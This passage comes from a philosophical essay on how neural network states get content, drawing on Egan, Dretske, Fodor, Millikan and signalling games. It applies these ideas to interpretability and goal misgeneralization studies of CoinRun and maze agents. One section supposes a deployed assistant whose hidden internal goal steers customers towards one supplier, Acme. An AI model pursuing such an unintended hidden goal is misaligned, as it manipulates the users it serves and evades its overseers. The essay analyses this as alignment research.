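*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) applies a related idea to networks that scientists use to study something else. It argues that a network represents its target because of the practices that justify scientists' inferences from one to the other, not because of an objective relation between them. For example, if scientists build background knowledge of the target into the network's architecture, they have some reason to trust what they infer about the target from the network's internal states.

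### Content as an explanatory gloss

The purposes that matter to the philosopher Frances Egan are those of the investigator. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, begins with a machine that adds. One mapping, R, groups the machine's physical states into symbols, and another, I, assigns numbers to the symbols. The machine adds if, whenever states p₁ and p₂ cause it to go into state p₃,

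I(R(p₁)) + I(R(p₂)) = I(R(p₃))

For example, the states that map to 2 and 3 cause the state that maps to 5. R picks out the vehicles, and I gives their contents. Egan regards the vehicles as no less real than genes.

On Egan's account, a theory of vision or navigation describes the mathematical function that a system computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and the conditions in the surroundings with which its states reliably vary. This is enough to explain when the system succeeds or fails. Everyday contents such as "fly" or "cheese" are a gloss that the investigator adds, outside the theory, to connect the mathematics with the ability that needed explaining. Investigators also assign contents when they have little or no theory, as placeholders that suggest what sort of mechanism to look for.

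Egan's example is the state in a frog's brain that makes its tongue shoot out. A scientist who wants to explain the frog's place in its environment will probably say that the state represents a fly. A scientist who wants to explain how the frog's visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Egan doubts that anyone could settle which is right without mentioning such interests. Investigators still can't assign just any content. A state can represent share prices, for example, only if it tracks them through some causal connection with the market. The view also allows for error, because once an investigator has good reason to assign the content "fly", the state misrepresents whenever it occurs without a fly.

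On Egan's view, "true" and "commonly believed" are both legitimate labels for the truth direction in language models, as long as the direction tracks both. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answers might choose "true", while someone studying how popular opinion gets into a model might choose "commonly believed". Egan can accept the objection that the two labels lead to different predictions about popular myths. How the direction responds to myths is a fact about what it varies with, which belongs in the theory, and researchers have to test it whichever label they use.

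Many of Egan's critics think that scientists take content more seriously than this. William Bechtel argues that research on the rat's place cells aimed to find out what the cells represent. Egan replies that the real discovery was what makes the cells fire and how their firing affects behaviour. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues that content belongs in the theory in some parts of the science. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies doubt that one can be both a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about their contents, and suspect that calling content a gloss is a way to avoid explaining it. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that investigators' interests help to determine content in addition to objective facts, and that she has argued in detail for the role of these interests.

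*Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that the mathematical contents Egan does keep in the theory fail widely accepted requirements on theories of content, such as determinacy. A simple circuit shows how determinacy could fail. If its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high, it computes "and" when high stands for 1 and "or" when high stands for 0. Egan could let the investigator's interests decide which function the circuit computes, but then the theory, not only the gloss, would depend on those interests.

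### The same model in a new job

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer factual questions, and a polling firm uses an identical copy to predict what the public would say. One of the model's states tracks the answer people usually give to a question, which is normally also the correct answer. The state helps the company because it carries information about the facts, and it helps the pollsters because it carries information about opinion. On Williams's account, it therefore represents facts in the company's copy and opinions in the pollsters' copy, although both copies perform the same computations. If most people believe a myth, the state misrepresents the facts in the company's copy but correctly represents opinion in the pollsters' copy.

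On this view, a contract with a new customer could change what an activation represents, which may seem incredible. Williams can reply that artefacts often change their meaning this way. If a village starts ringing its church bell to warn of floods, the sound comes to mean something new, though the bell itself is the same. This reply is harder to apply if both firms send their questions to a single running model. A defender could say that the model's states have different contents relative to different jobs, or that the system is the model together with the product built around it. In either case, "this state represents the facts" is incomplete until someone specifies the job.

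On Ruyant's account, one customer's decision to use a system differently doesn't change the content unless the makers, an institution or established practice accepts the new use. On Egan's account, a new job changes the content only if investigators now want to explain something different. Someone explaining accurate poll predictions would describe the state as tracking opinion, while someone explaining correct answers to factual questions would describe it as tracking the facts. This is much less surprising than Williams's result, since only the gloss has changed. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan accepts that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.

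### A goal that nobody wanted

Suppose a company deploys an assistant to compare suppliers, and the assistant steers customers towards one of them, Acme, whatever they need. Nobody designed, deployed or used it to do this. One of its internal states does nothing except keep the assistant promoting Acme. A safety researcher would want to read this state more than any other. On Williams's definitions, however, the state represents nothing, because it contributes to no deployment function and so has no function of carrying information.

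Williams's account can recover some of the missing content. The assistant has to represent Acme to do its proper job, and an unwanted goal could use that representation. Similarly, the mouse that runs to an empty corner may rely on representations of position that would help it reach cheese elsewhere. The way a state steers the assistant would make it a goal of promoting Acme rather than a belief about Acme. But this works only for goals whose parts have some legitimate use. A goal involving one of the "alien" features that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe might have no such parts.

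Another possible reply is that the state is a malfunctioning part. If its job were to record the most suitable supplier, and it always recorded Acme, it would represent Acme as the most suitable and often be wrong. Ruyant makes a similar suggestion about whole models. Developers intend a language model to represent the writing of a helpful and harmless assistant, and a model that has absorbed other values may misrepresent that writing. We could accept both descriptions of failure and still not know what the model is pursuing.

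Researchers could also use the assistant to demonstrate its bias, much as Langosco and colleagues used their mouse. The states that produce the bias would then contribute to a deployment function and could have contents. But they would acquire those contents only after somebody had noticed the bias, so the contents could not help researchers find it.

A mixed theory would do better. If human raters happened to prefer answers that recommended Acme, training may have given the state a selected function that nobody intended, and that function could determine the state's content. To adopt it, Williams would have to give up the claim that deployment functions can replace selected ones, at least for unwanted goals.

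Egan's view handles the case more easily. An investigator who wants to explain why the assistant keeps recommending Acme can gloss the state as "promote Acme", whether or not anyone wanted it to have that effect. It may seem wrong that a dangerous aim should have no definite content until somebody takes an interest in it. Egan can reply that the vehicle and its effects exist all along, and that the vehicle does the harm. (Rajcic and Søgaard go further and hold that goals themselves depend on the observer.)

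### What the investigator has to know

Step 2 of the circularity argument says that content depends on what the system is for. This is true on Williams's account if "what the system is for" means the deployment function, and on Ruyant's if it means accepted use. On Egan's account, everyday content depends on the task, which is the performance the investigator is trying to explain, so step 2 holds only if a system is "for" whatever somebody happens to be studying.

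People can know the purposes of designers, users and investigators without knowing the model's goals. An investigator can ask a company why it deployed an assistant, or ask a scientist what needs explaining, although their purposes may be vague and a developer and a customer may disagree about what a product is for.

For example, a researcher working for the games company knows that the company wants cheese. The researcher can test whether channel 55 helps the maze agent fetch the cheese by carrying information about the cheese's position, as the patching results suggest. On Williams's account, a positive result would be enough to interpret the channel as "cheese here", even if nobody yet knew whether the agent was pursuing the cheese or the corner.

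## Can a state be mistaken without a standard of success?

Selected functions and deployment functions both allow for error by setting a standard that a state can fail to meet. If there is no other way to explain error, step 2 of the circularity argument is hard to avoid, since a state that could never be wrong would hardly count as representing anything. The obvious alternative to try is explaining error by facts about causes and probabilities.

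### The disjunction problem

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. We would call this a mistake. But if foxes can cause the belief, then on this theory its content is "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. Any cause that might have made the belief false is instead included in its content, so the belief is true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives the belief a disjunctive content when it should be just "a cat".

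Probabilities might help, since cats cause the belief far more often than foxes do. An invented example shows why frequency alone isn't enough. A small animal lives where a predator is nearby 10% of the time. One unit in its brain fires in 90% of those cases, and in 20% of the rest. Over 1,000 occasions, the counts are:

| | Predator | No predator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 90 | 180 | 270 |
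| Unit is silent | 10 | 720 | 730 |

When the unit fires, a predator is present only one time in three. Suppose swaying branches cause all the false alarms. If a state represents its most likely cause, the unit represents branches, and it is wrong whenever there is a predator. "Predator or branch" is even more probable, because it covers every firing. Roche and Sober show in *Disjunction and Distality* that this doesn't depend on the numbers. If two causes never occur together and each sometimes accompanies the state, then "one or the other" is always more probable given the state than either cause alone.

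### A repair that mentions no payoffs

A better theory compares the probability of a predator when the unit fires with its probability in general:

P(predator | fires) / P(predator) = 0.333 / 0.1 ≈ 3.3

P(no predator | fires) / P(no predator) = 0.667 / 0.9 ≈ 0.74

A predator is more than three times as likely when the unit fires. If a state represents what it makes more probable, the unit means "predator", and two-thirds of its firings are false. The calculation doesn't involve running away or being eaten. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) consider it obvious that misrepresentation is possible if content is positive correlation. A correlation can have exceptions, which count as errors on this view.

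Firing also makes branches more probable. Suppose they sway nearby on 300 of the 1,000 occasions, never when a predator is there, and set the unit off on 180 of them. Firing then raises the probability of a branch by a factor of 2.2 and of "predator or branch" by a factor of 2.5. The predator still has the highest ratio, and the disjunction's ratio can never be higher than those of both its parts. By Bayes' theorem, each ratio equals the rate at which the unit fires for that cause, divided by its overall rate of firing. The rate for "predator or branch" is a weighted average of the rates for predators (90%) and branches (60%), so it can't be higher than both.

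Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) proposes that content depends on which conditional probabilities are higher than others. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argues that a theory of content can solve the problem of misrepresentation without appealing to functions.

The result depends on dividing the probabilities. If we subtract instead, firing adds 23 percentage points to the probability of a predator, 37 to that of a branch and 60 to that of "predator or branch". When two causes never occur together, the gain for the disjunction is the sum of their separate gains, so it is the largest of the three whenever both are positive.

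Dividing has its own drawback because it favours narrow contents. Suppose two-thirds of the predators are in the open, where the unit always detects them, and the rest are in long grass, where it detects 70%. The ratio is 3.7 for "predator in the open" and only 3.3 for "predator", so a firing at a predator in the grass would count as a mistake. To prevent this, the theory has to restrict which contents are candidates. The philosopher Robert Rupert, for example, restricts a similar theory to natural kinds, such as species.

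There can be error without a standard of success, though not always where we would expect it. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián discuss droneflies, harmless insects that look like honeybees. Predators that avoid bees tend to avoid droneflies too. As droneflies become common, looking like a bee protects real bees less, and bees might evolve to look less like typical bees. Droneflies could then set off the predator's "bee" state more reliably than bees do. On Usher's theory the state would then mean "dronefly", which would not explain why the predator refuses a harmless meal. Rupert seems willing to accept a similar result about animals that choose mates of the wrong species. His position is consistent, but the contents it yields no longer help to explain what the animals do.

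The theory also has to specify when to measure the probabilities. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who wears prism glasses that flip the visual image, and so reaches left for an object on the right. Their visual states carry as much information about location as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't show that the states are misleading. A defender can reply that the content was fixed by correlations from before the person put on the glasses. But if the person wears them for years, at some point the new correlations should count instead, and probabilities alone don't determine when. Isaac (2018) tries to use this kind of difficulty to explain misrepresentation. Information theory assumes, roughly, that statistics from a long enough run reflect the underlying probabilities, and Isaac suggests that failures of this assumption could help explain how states misrepresent.

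### A large dark shape

Now suppose that every predator in the animal's habitat is a large dark shape, and that nothing else there is. The unit fires for 90% of predators and therefore for 90% of large dark shapes, and firing raises the probability of each by a factor of 3.3. As with the cheese and the reward in the training mazes, these probabilities can't favour one content over the other. But if an experimenter puts up a large dark cardboard cut-out and the unit fires, the firing is wrong if it means "predator" and right if it means "large dark shape".

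When one thing causes the other and the coincidence isn't perfect, the probabilities do favour one of them, but usually the one nearer to the unit. Suppose predators affect the unit only by casting a dark patch on the animal's retina. They do so 90% of the time, other things cast such a patch on 20% of the remaining occasions, and the unit fires whenever the patch occurs. Firing now raises the probability of the patch by a factor of 3.7, which is more than it does for the predator. Roche and Sober show that this is general. If B is the state's occurrence, X the distant cause and C a nearer cause through which X has its effect, then

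P(B|X) − P(B) = [P(B|C) − P(B)] × [P(C|X) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The last fraction is less than 1 unless X always produces C, so X raises the probability of the state less than C does. This is called the distality problem. Roche and Sober tested 8 basic theories that use only probabilities and causal relations, along with 240 combinations of them. Some solved the disjunction problem and others solved the distality problem, but none solved both. They found a formula that solves both by squaring the probabilities, but it fails if both causes make the state more likely, as predators and branches do, and nobody has a good reason for squaring them.

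A neural network has this problem at every layer, because each layer responds to the outside world only through the one before. On a purely statistical theory, channel 55 will tend to represent activations in an earlier layer instead of anything in the maze. Artiga and Sebastián make the same point about a brain area that scientists usually take to represent faces. Its activity probably depends more closely on the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, than on faces.

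### Learning periods, dependence and experiments

Dretske's early solution was to let only the learning period fix content. If the young animal learned where no branches swayed, every firing in that period could have coincided with a predator, and later firings at branches would be errors. But a branch would have set off the unit during the learning period too, had one been there, and it seems odd that its absence should change what the unit means. Artiga and Sebastián report wide agreement that the original difficulties return within the learning period. For example, the large dark shape was present throughout learning as well, so the learning period doesn't settle whether the unit represents the shape or the predator. A neural network's training at least has a definite end, but in Langosco and colleagues' experiment the cheese was in the corner throughout training, so the same difficulty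 arises.

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who made the disjunction problem famous, proposed in 1987 that a state represents the cause on which its other causes depend. Foxes make Joan think "cat" only because cats do. If cats stopped having this effect, foxes would too, but cats could still have it if foxes didn't. This theory, called asymmetric dependence, doesn't refer to purposes.

Whether Fodor's theory works for the predator unit depends on how we imagine predators losing their effect on it. If we rewire the unit to ignore anything that looks like a predator, branches lose their effect too, as Fodor needs. If we instead paint the predators white, they lose their effect but branches keep theirs. Choosing rewiring as the relevant change because the unit is there to detect predators appeals to a function. Predators also set off the unit because they are large and dark, so their effect seems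 to depend on the effect of large dark shapes. That makes "large dark shape" a better candidate than "predator" for the unit's content under the theory.

A researcher can also make such changes rather than imagine them. If the unit fires at the cardboard cut-out but not at a white predator, it responds to size and darkness, even though "predator" fitted everything in the habitat equally well. This experiment needs no assumption about what the unit is for. It is easier to do with networks than with animals, since a researcher can put a yellow block in the maze or turn the cheese grey. Some pairs of properties cannot be separated this way. In any Othello position, however strange, the squares that are "mine" are exactly those that are neither empty nor "yours". This ambiguity is fairly harmless, since a state that is correct under one description is always correct under the other.

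A more serious limitation is that the experiment shows what makes the unit fire, but not whether firing at the cut-out is a mistake. Two people can accept every result and still disagree about whether the unit correctly registered a large dark shape or mistakenly registered a predator.

### Flies, pellets and functions

Dretske introduced functions in 1986 to settle this kind of disagreement, but he also found a case in which they didn't. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake, but it is one only if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly. The magnets helped the bacteria's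 ancestors by indicating both.

Dretske concluded that a creature definitely represents the more distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing. An animal that can learn to recognise predators by smell and by other animals' cries has no fixed list of nearer causes for its unit to represent. This helps rule out the patch on the retina, but is less help in ruling out the large dark shape, because the smell and the cries also accompany a large dark animal.

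The best-known example is a frog that snaps at flies and also at pellets that an experimenter throws past it. Fodor imagined a pond where flies are the only small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies there was exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so the frog's history seems to fit both "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing".

Millikan and Neander answer Fodor differently. Millikan holds that the frog's state means "frog food", because food made snapping worthwhile, so the state is false when a pellet causes it. For Neander, it means roughly "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's eyes can respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake. Neander still allows for error, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Other philosophers prefer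 "fly", or "small, dark, moving frog food".

Millikan and Neander could agree on everything that happened to the frog's ancestors and still disagree about which part of that history fixes content. Neander's choice fits the science of vision better, since standard theories hold that the brain represents surface features before it represents properties such as being food. Millikan's choice makes better sense of why a frog would snap at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman argued in 2021 that the content is mildly indeterminate, like that of vague words, which would explain why philosophers can't agree on it. Knowing what selection favoured hasn't been enough to choose between the candidate contents.

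### Signalling games

Simple models of communication let us vary payoffs and probabilities separately. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, trace these models to a 1969 book by David Lewis, which begins with cases like Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea. In a signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world but can only send signals, while a receiver sees only the signals but can act. The receiver's act brings each of them a payoff. Lewis assumed that both choose rationally. Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so the model could also apply to creatures that don't reason.

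For Skyrms, a signal's content is a list of how much the signal changes the probability of each state, measured as the logarithm of the ratio used above. The predator unit's list would be about +1.7 for a predator and −0.4 for no predator. Skyrms also allows a signal to have content that could be put into a sentence, but only if the signal rules out some state completely. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch shows that such content can never be false. A monkey's alarm call rules out a cheetah only if the call never occurs when a cheetah is there, but it would have to occur then to be false about the cheetah.

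Birch proposes that a signal means what it would indicate at the nearest "separating equilibrium", a stable arrangement with a different signal for each state. Birch presents this as an alternative to explaining meaning by function, partly because misrepresentation isn't always malfunction. An animal that deceives another for its own benefit may be working perfectly. But payoffs help determine which arrangements are stable, so Birch's account still relies on a standard of success, even without appealing to functions.

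*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) defines two kinds of content without trying to choose between them. Informational content is the probability of each state given the signal. Functional content is how much each state helps to keep the sender's and receiver's behaviour stable. It is measured against a baseline, which is how well each party would do if the receiver ignored all signals and always performed the single best act. A state counts towards a signal's functional content only if both parties do better than this baseline when the sender uses the signal in that state. It counts for more if the gain is larger or the state more probable.

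If the sender gives a different signal for every state and the receiver always responds with the worst possible act, the signals have perfect informational content and no functional content. The two kinds of content can also differ when signalling benefits both parties. In one game, three states are equally likely but the sender has only two signals, so it uses signal A for both state 1 and state 2. The receiver's response to A earns each party 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, and the baseline is 4. The informational content of A is "state 1 or state 2", but its functional content is "state 1", because the response beats the baseline only in that state. When the sender uses A in state 2, the signal is therefore true on the informational reading but false on the functional one. Firing ratios don't distinguish the two states, since A makes each 1.5 times as likely.

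That verdict depends on the payoffs. If the response's payoff in state 2 were 5 instead of 4, the baseline would still be 4, the gains would be 3 and 1, and the functional content would be 75% state 1 and 25% state 2. The signal would no longer be false in state 2, even though nobody had changed how they sent or responded to it. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to define functional content.

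One argument for functional content is that we need it to understand deception. In one signalling game, males use a costly signal to advertise their quality, but half the males who send it are of low quality. The signal is therefore compatible with either quality, yet its functional content is "high quality", so a low-quality male who sends it is lying. This case is less of a problem for purpose-free theories than it seems, because the ratio rule also assigns the content "high quality", without using the payoffs. High-quality males always send the signal and low-quality males only sometimes do, so the signal raises the probability of high quality.

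A standard of success based on payoffs also has to specify whose payoffs count. In one game that Shea and colleagues describe, the sender benefits from a signal only in state 1 and the receiver only in state 2. The signal then has a different functional content for each, and the rule for combining the two contents gives no result.

Payoffs alone don't separate the predator from the large dark shape either. If the two always go together, a table of payoffs for "predator" has the same numbers as a table for "large dark shape". To tell them apart, we have to ask why running away helps the animal. Running from a cardboard cut-out gains it nothing, while running from a white predator could save its life. We can investigate the unit's content by changing what the animal sees, which shows that the unit responds to large dark shapes. Neander's theory gives more weight to this kind of fact. We can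 also change what the animal runs from, which shows that running is useful because it gets the animal away from predators. Millikan's theory gives more weight to that kind of fact, and only this second experiment needs a standard of success.

### How much of step 2 is left

Step 2 is too strong as a claim about all content. Once we fix the period and the list of possible contents, probabilities alone are enough for the predator unit to be wrong about a swaying branch. Experiments can then show which of several properties the unit responds to, even if those properties always occurred together before. This is enough for many claims in interpretability. For example, researchers can establish that a state tracks a yellow blob in a maze, or a disc on an Othello board, without deciding what counts as success for the network.

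Step 2 is much more plausible for contents that go beyond what a state responds to. Whether a state means "predator" instead of "large dark shape", "food" instead of "small, dark, moving thing", or "reward" instead of "yellow blob" seems to depend on what made the response useful. Even there, a standard of success is only part of what we need, since Millikan and Neander can agree about what helped the frog's ancestors and still disagree about whether the frog misrepresents a pellet.

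## Is the function that fixes content the same thing as the system's goal?

Step 3 of the circularity argument is the claim that a system's goal is whatever the system is for. Even if some standard of success helps settle whether a state means "reward" or "yellow blob", an investigator needs to know the system's goal first only if that standard is the goal.

### Antlers, swallows and plankton

It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) uses this example to distinguish functions from goals. Any trait, whether a body part or a behaviour, can have a function, but goals belong to activities and, through them, to the whole animal. We can say that the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, or equally that this is the swallow's goal in flying south. A heart's function is to pump blood, but the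 animal isn't trying to pump blood.

Function and goal are easy to confuse because they often coincide. If a bird dances to attract mates, it makes little difference whether we call this the dance's function or its goal. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright described a case where they differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, but Wright took the function of the behaviour to be keeping their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the real benefit is probably avoiding predators. On either account, a biologist could discover the goal without knowing how the behaviour helped the plankton's ancestors, or vice versa.

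Inferring a system's goal from the functions of its parts also requires an assumption, which Okasha calls unity of purpose. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climbing helps the fluke complete its life cycle, while the ant's other behaviour helps the ant. A biologist who treats the ant as a single agent with one goal will therefore misunderstand what it does.

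### The agent that learned to run right

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on it, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. After training, they put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

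Before they moved the coin, the researchers had the whole training history, including the levels, the reward rule and the learning algorithm. They could have worked out which effects had earned reward, but they couldn't tell from the agent's performance in training whether it was heading for the coin or just heading right. So a researcher can know a system's training history without knowing which goal the training produced. If selected functions fix content, a researcher with the records can interpret the agent's states first and then use them as evidence about its goal. This is the main reply to the circularity argument, and it works against step 3 as stated.

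Later studies confirm that ordinary success reveals little about a system's goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of the test levels, while a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, some agents did badly by the true reward on levels where it differed from a substitute goal, but could still pursue the substitute, which no training run had rewarded.

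Changing a system's training history can change its goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to produce an agent that pursued coins anywhere. The training history is therefore good evidence about the goal, though nobody could have calculated these thresholds from the reward rule.

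### A unit that is active near the coin

The finished agent might contain a unit that is active whenever the coin is near. Both what the unit represents and what the agent is for depend on which account of function we use.

| Source of the function | What the unit represents | What the agent is for |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, judged by how later layers used the unit (Millikan) | "The rewarding thing is near", if they used it to get there | Reaching the coin |
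| Selection, judged by what the unit responds to (Neander) | A coin-like shape or the end wall, whichever activates it | Reaching the coin |
| Deployment by a company that wants coins | "The coin is near", if this information helps to fetch it | Fetching coins |
| Deployment by researchers demonstrating a failure | Whatever the unit tracks that helps to produce the failure | Demonstrating the failure |
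| The task of explaining high training scores | "The coin is near", if this helps to explain them | Reaching the coin, for the purposes of the explanation |

The function is not the same as the goal on any of these accounts. The last column never contains "running right", even though the agent runs right wherever the coin is.

The real agent may not have such a unit. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to decide, at each step, whether a CoinRun agent should act alone or get help from an expert. One version of this network received the screen image and asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. Another version received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. It asked for help less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%),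 and it tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't capture the coin's existence.

The evidence is indirect. Asking for help near ledges worked well, so the second helper had little reason to look for signs of a coin, and an earlier layer might contain information that the second-to-last layer has lost. Probing every layer would be a better test. Still, we should expect this result if training keeps only what is useful, because an agent that runs right anyway gains nothing from recognising a coin at the end.

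It also fits the proposal in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) that the descriptive and evaluative sides of an agent's model of the world develop together, from its goal. Standard theories of reinforcement learning instead keep an agent's description of the world separate from the rewards it receives. If the proposal is right, goals would then help cause an agent to represent some things and not others. But we might still be able to tell what the agent represents without knowing its goal. For example, an interest in stamps may explain why someone can tell two similar stamps apart, but we don't need to know about that interest to test whether they can.

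### A goal has a content of its own

Someone could accept all this and still raise a stronger form of the worry, that a goal is itself a directive state. Such a state represents how things are to be made, so a theory of content has to explain why it represents one outcome and not another. This is hard to avoid on the account of goals that Okasha finds most promising, in which the animal has an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. Okasha thinks attempts to define goals by behaviour alone have failed, because what a system does is nearly always compatible with several goals. Such attempts also have trouble explaining the goal of a salmon that swims towards a stream that has dried up.

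In the training levels, running right, reaching the wall and touching the coin always went together. So if a directive state represents whatever training or natural selection favoured it for bringing about, the training levels don't seem to determine which of the three it represents.

The learning rule doesn't separate them either. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains a common rule called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

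R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a corridor takes three steps to cross and has a coin worth 10 at the end. γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and each update makes the full adjustment. The first trip raises the estimate for the last step to 10, the second raises the middle step's to 9, and the third raises the first step's to 8.1. Every number would be the same if the agent had earned the 10 for touching the wall instead. CoinRun agents learn by a different algorithm, but their reward is also only a number.

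A defender of teleosemantics can answer that a history includes causes as well as coincidences. The game's program checked whether the character had touched the coin, so the coin caused the reward and the wall did not. This seems right, and it rules out the wall, but not running right, because that is how the agent got to the coin. Selection favours every useful link in such a chain, as it did with the antelope's haemoglobin, and Okasha thinks that calling one link "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

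If we settle on the coin anyway, then the agent has the goal of reaching the coin, even though it jumps over a coin in its path. That content is definite, but it doesn't help a safety researcher predict where the agent will go next.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, even the training history doesn't settle what an agent's goal is. They rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which the line was in the way. In training, the rewarded object was both yellow and a diagonal line, and nothing in the reward rule determines which property earned the reward. "Get the yellow thing" and "get the diagonal line" therefore fit the training history equally well.

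*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation "goal-environment ambiguity", where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Ambiguity about an Othello square was harmless because "mine" and "neither empty nor yours" can never apply to different squares, but here the candidate goals lead to different behaviour as soon as somebody moves the coin.

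Experiments can narrow down what the agent steers towards. Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent pass through the end wall, to find out whether it had been heading for the wall or simply moving right. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. But no training level had a wall the agent could pass through, so this behaviour isn't part of what training selected. Using it to settle the content of the agent's goal means letting the agent's present dispositions, as well as its history, help fix content.

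The circularity is gone, because none of this required knowing the goal in advance. But the goal's content may still be indeterminate, since the history may support several contents equally well in exactly the cases where researchers most want an answer.

### When beliefs depend on desires

Some theories do make the content of a belief depend on what the believer wants. In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. He suggested that it is reasonable to say the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous because its behaviour is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in the 1990s into a theory called success semantics. On this theory, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desire behind the action. If a thirsty animal's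 inner state sends it to the river, and the trip satisfies its thirst exactly when there is water in the river, the state is a belief that there is water in the river.

This explains beliefs by assuming that we already know what would satisfy a desire. We might add that a desire is for whatever outcome would result from acting on it if the animal's beliefs were true. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of a 1993 book, David Papineau compares this move to solving "a single equation with two unknowns". Both statements express the same principle, that actions based on true beliefs satisfy desires. As with the mouse in the empty corner, this principle constrains beliefs and desires only in combination.

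Whyte started with basic desires. On his account, a basic desire is for whatever makes the desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to that result. Eating cherries stops a craving for cherries and makes us more likely to repeat whatever got us the cherries. Convincing imitations would do the same, so Whyte had to limit the account to normal conditions, and critics doubt that anyone can specify these without assuming what the desire is for. Papineau adds that salted peanuts make us want more peanuts, and that frequent trips to the corner shop for chocolate don't make us want to visit the shop for its own sake. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that more recent versions of success semantics leave important problems unsolved.

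Whyte's account fits trained networks badly. If training had continued after the researchers moved the coin, touching the coin would have strengthened the agent's behaviour, but running past it would not. On Whyte's account, that suggests the agent desires the coin, even though it ignores coins. It is also unclear what the reward could satisfy. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin points out that in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the reward changes the weights only after the network has finished processing the input. The reward doesn't affect that processing, so it doesn't make any active state go away.

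Papineau's own solution uses biological purpose as the missing second equation. A desire's content is the result that natural selection or learning favoured it for producing. Beliefs have no results of their own. Their purpose is to help produce whatever results the agent's desires are for, and a belief is true under the conditions in which the actions it prompts produce those results. Desires therefore get their contents first, and beliefs get theirs from desires. Because selection doesn't need an interpreter, this account also avoids a regress that Papineau describes in *Teleosemantics*. If one state gets its content from another state that interprets it, we have to ask where the second state gets its content.

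One objection is that some beliefs seem useful because they are false. Natural selection may have made people inclined to believe they won't be hurt in battle, since those who believe it don't flinch. Papineau replies that preventing flinching is a special purpose of the belief, which works by overriding the normal one. A coward who wants above all to stay unhurt, and goes into battle because he believes he is safe, gets what he wants only if the belief is true.

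Of the theories that appeal to selection, this one comes closest to the circularity argument, because on this theory we can't interpret a system's beliefs without knowing what its desires are for. But we can learn what the desires are for from the system's history, without interpreting its beliefs first, so the theory isn't circular. However, to the extent that the history doesn't settle what the desires are for, it doesn't settle the content of the beliefs either. Suppose some state makes the CoinRun agent jump across a gap. If the agent wants the coin, the state is true when the jump leads to the coin, but if it wants to go right, the state is true when the jump leads further right.

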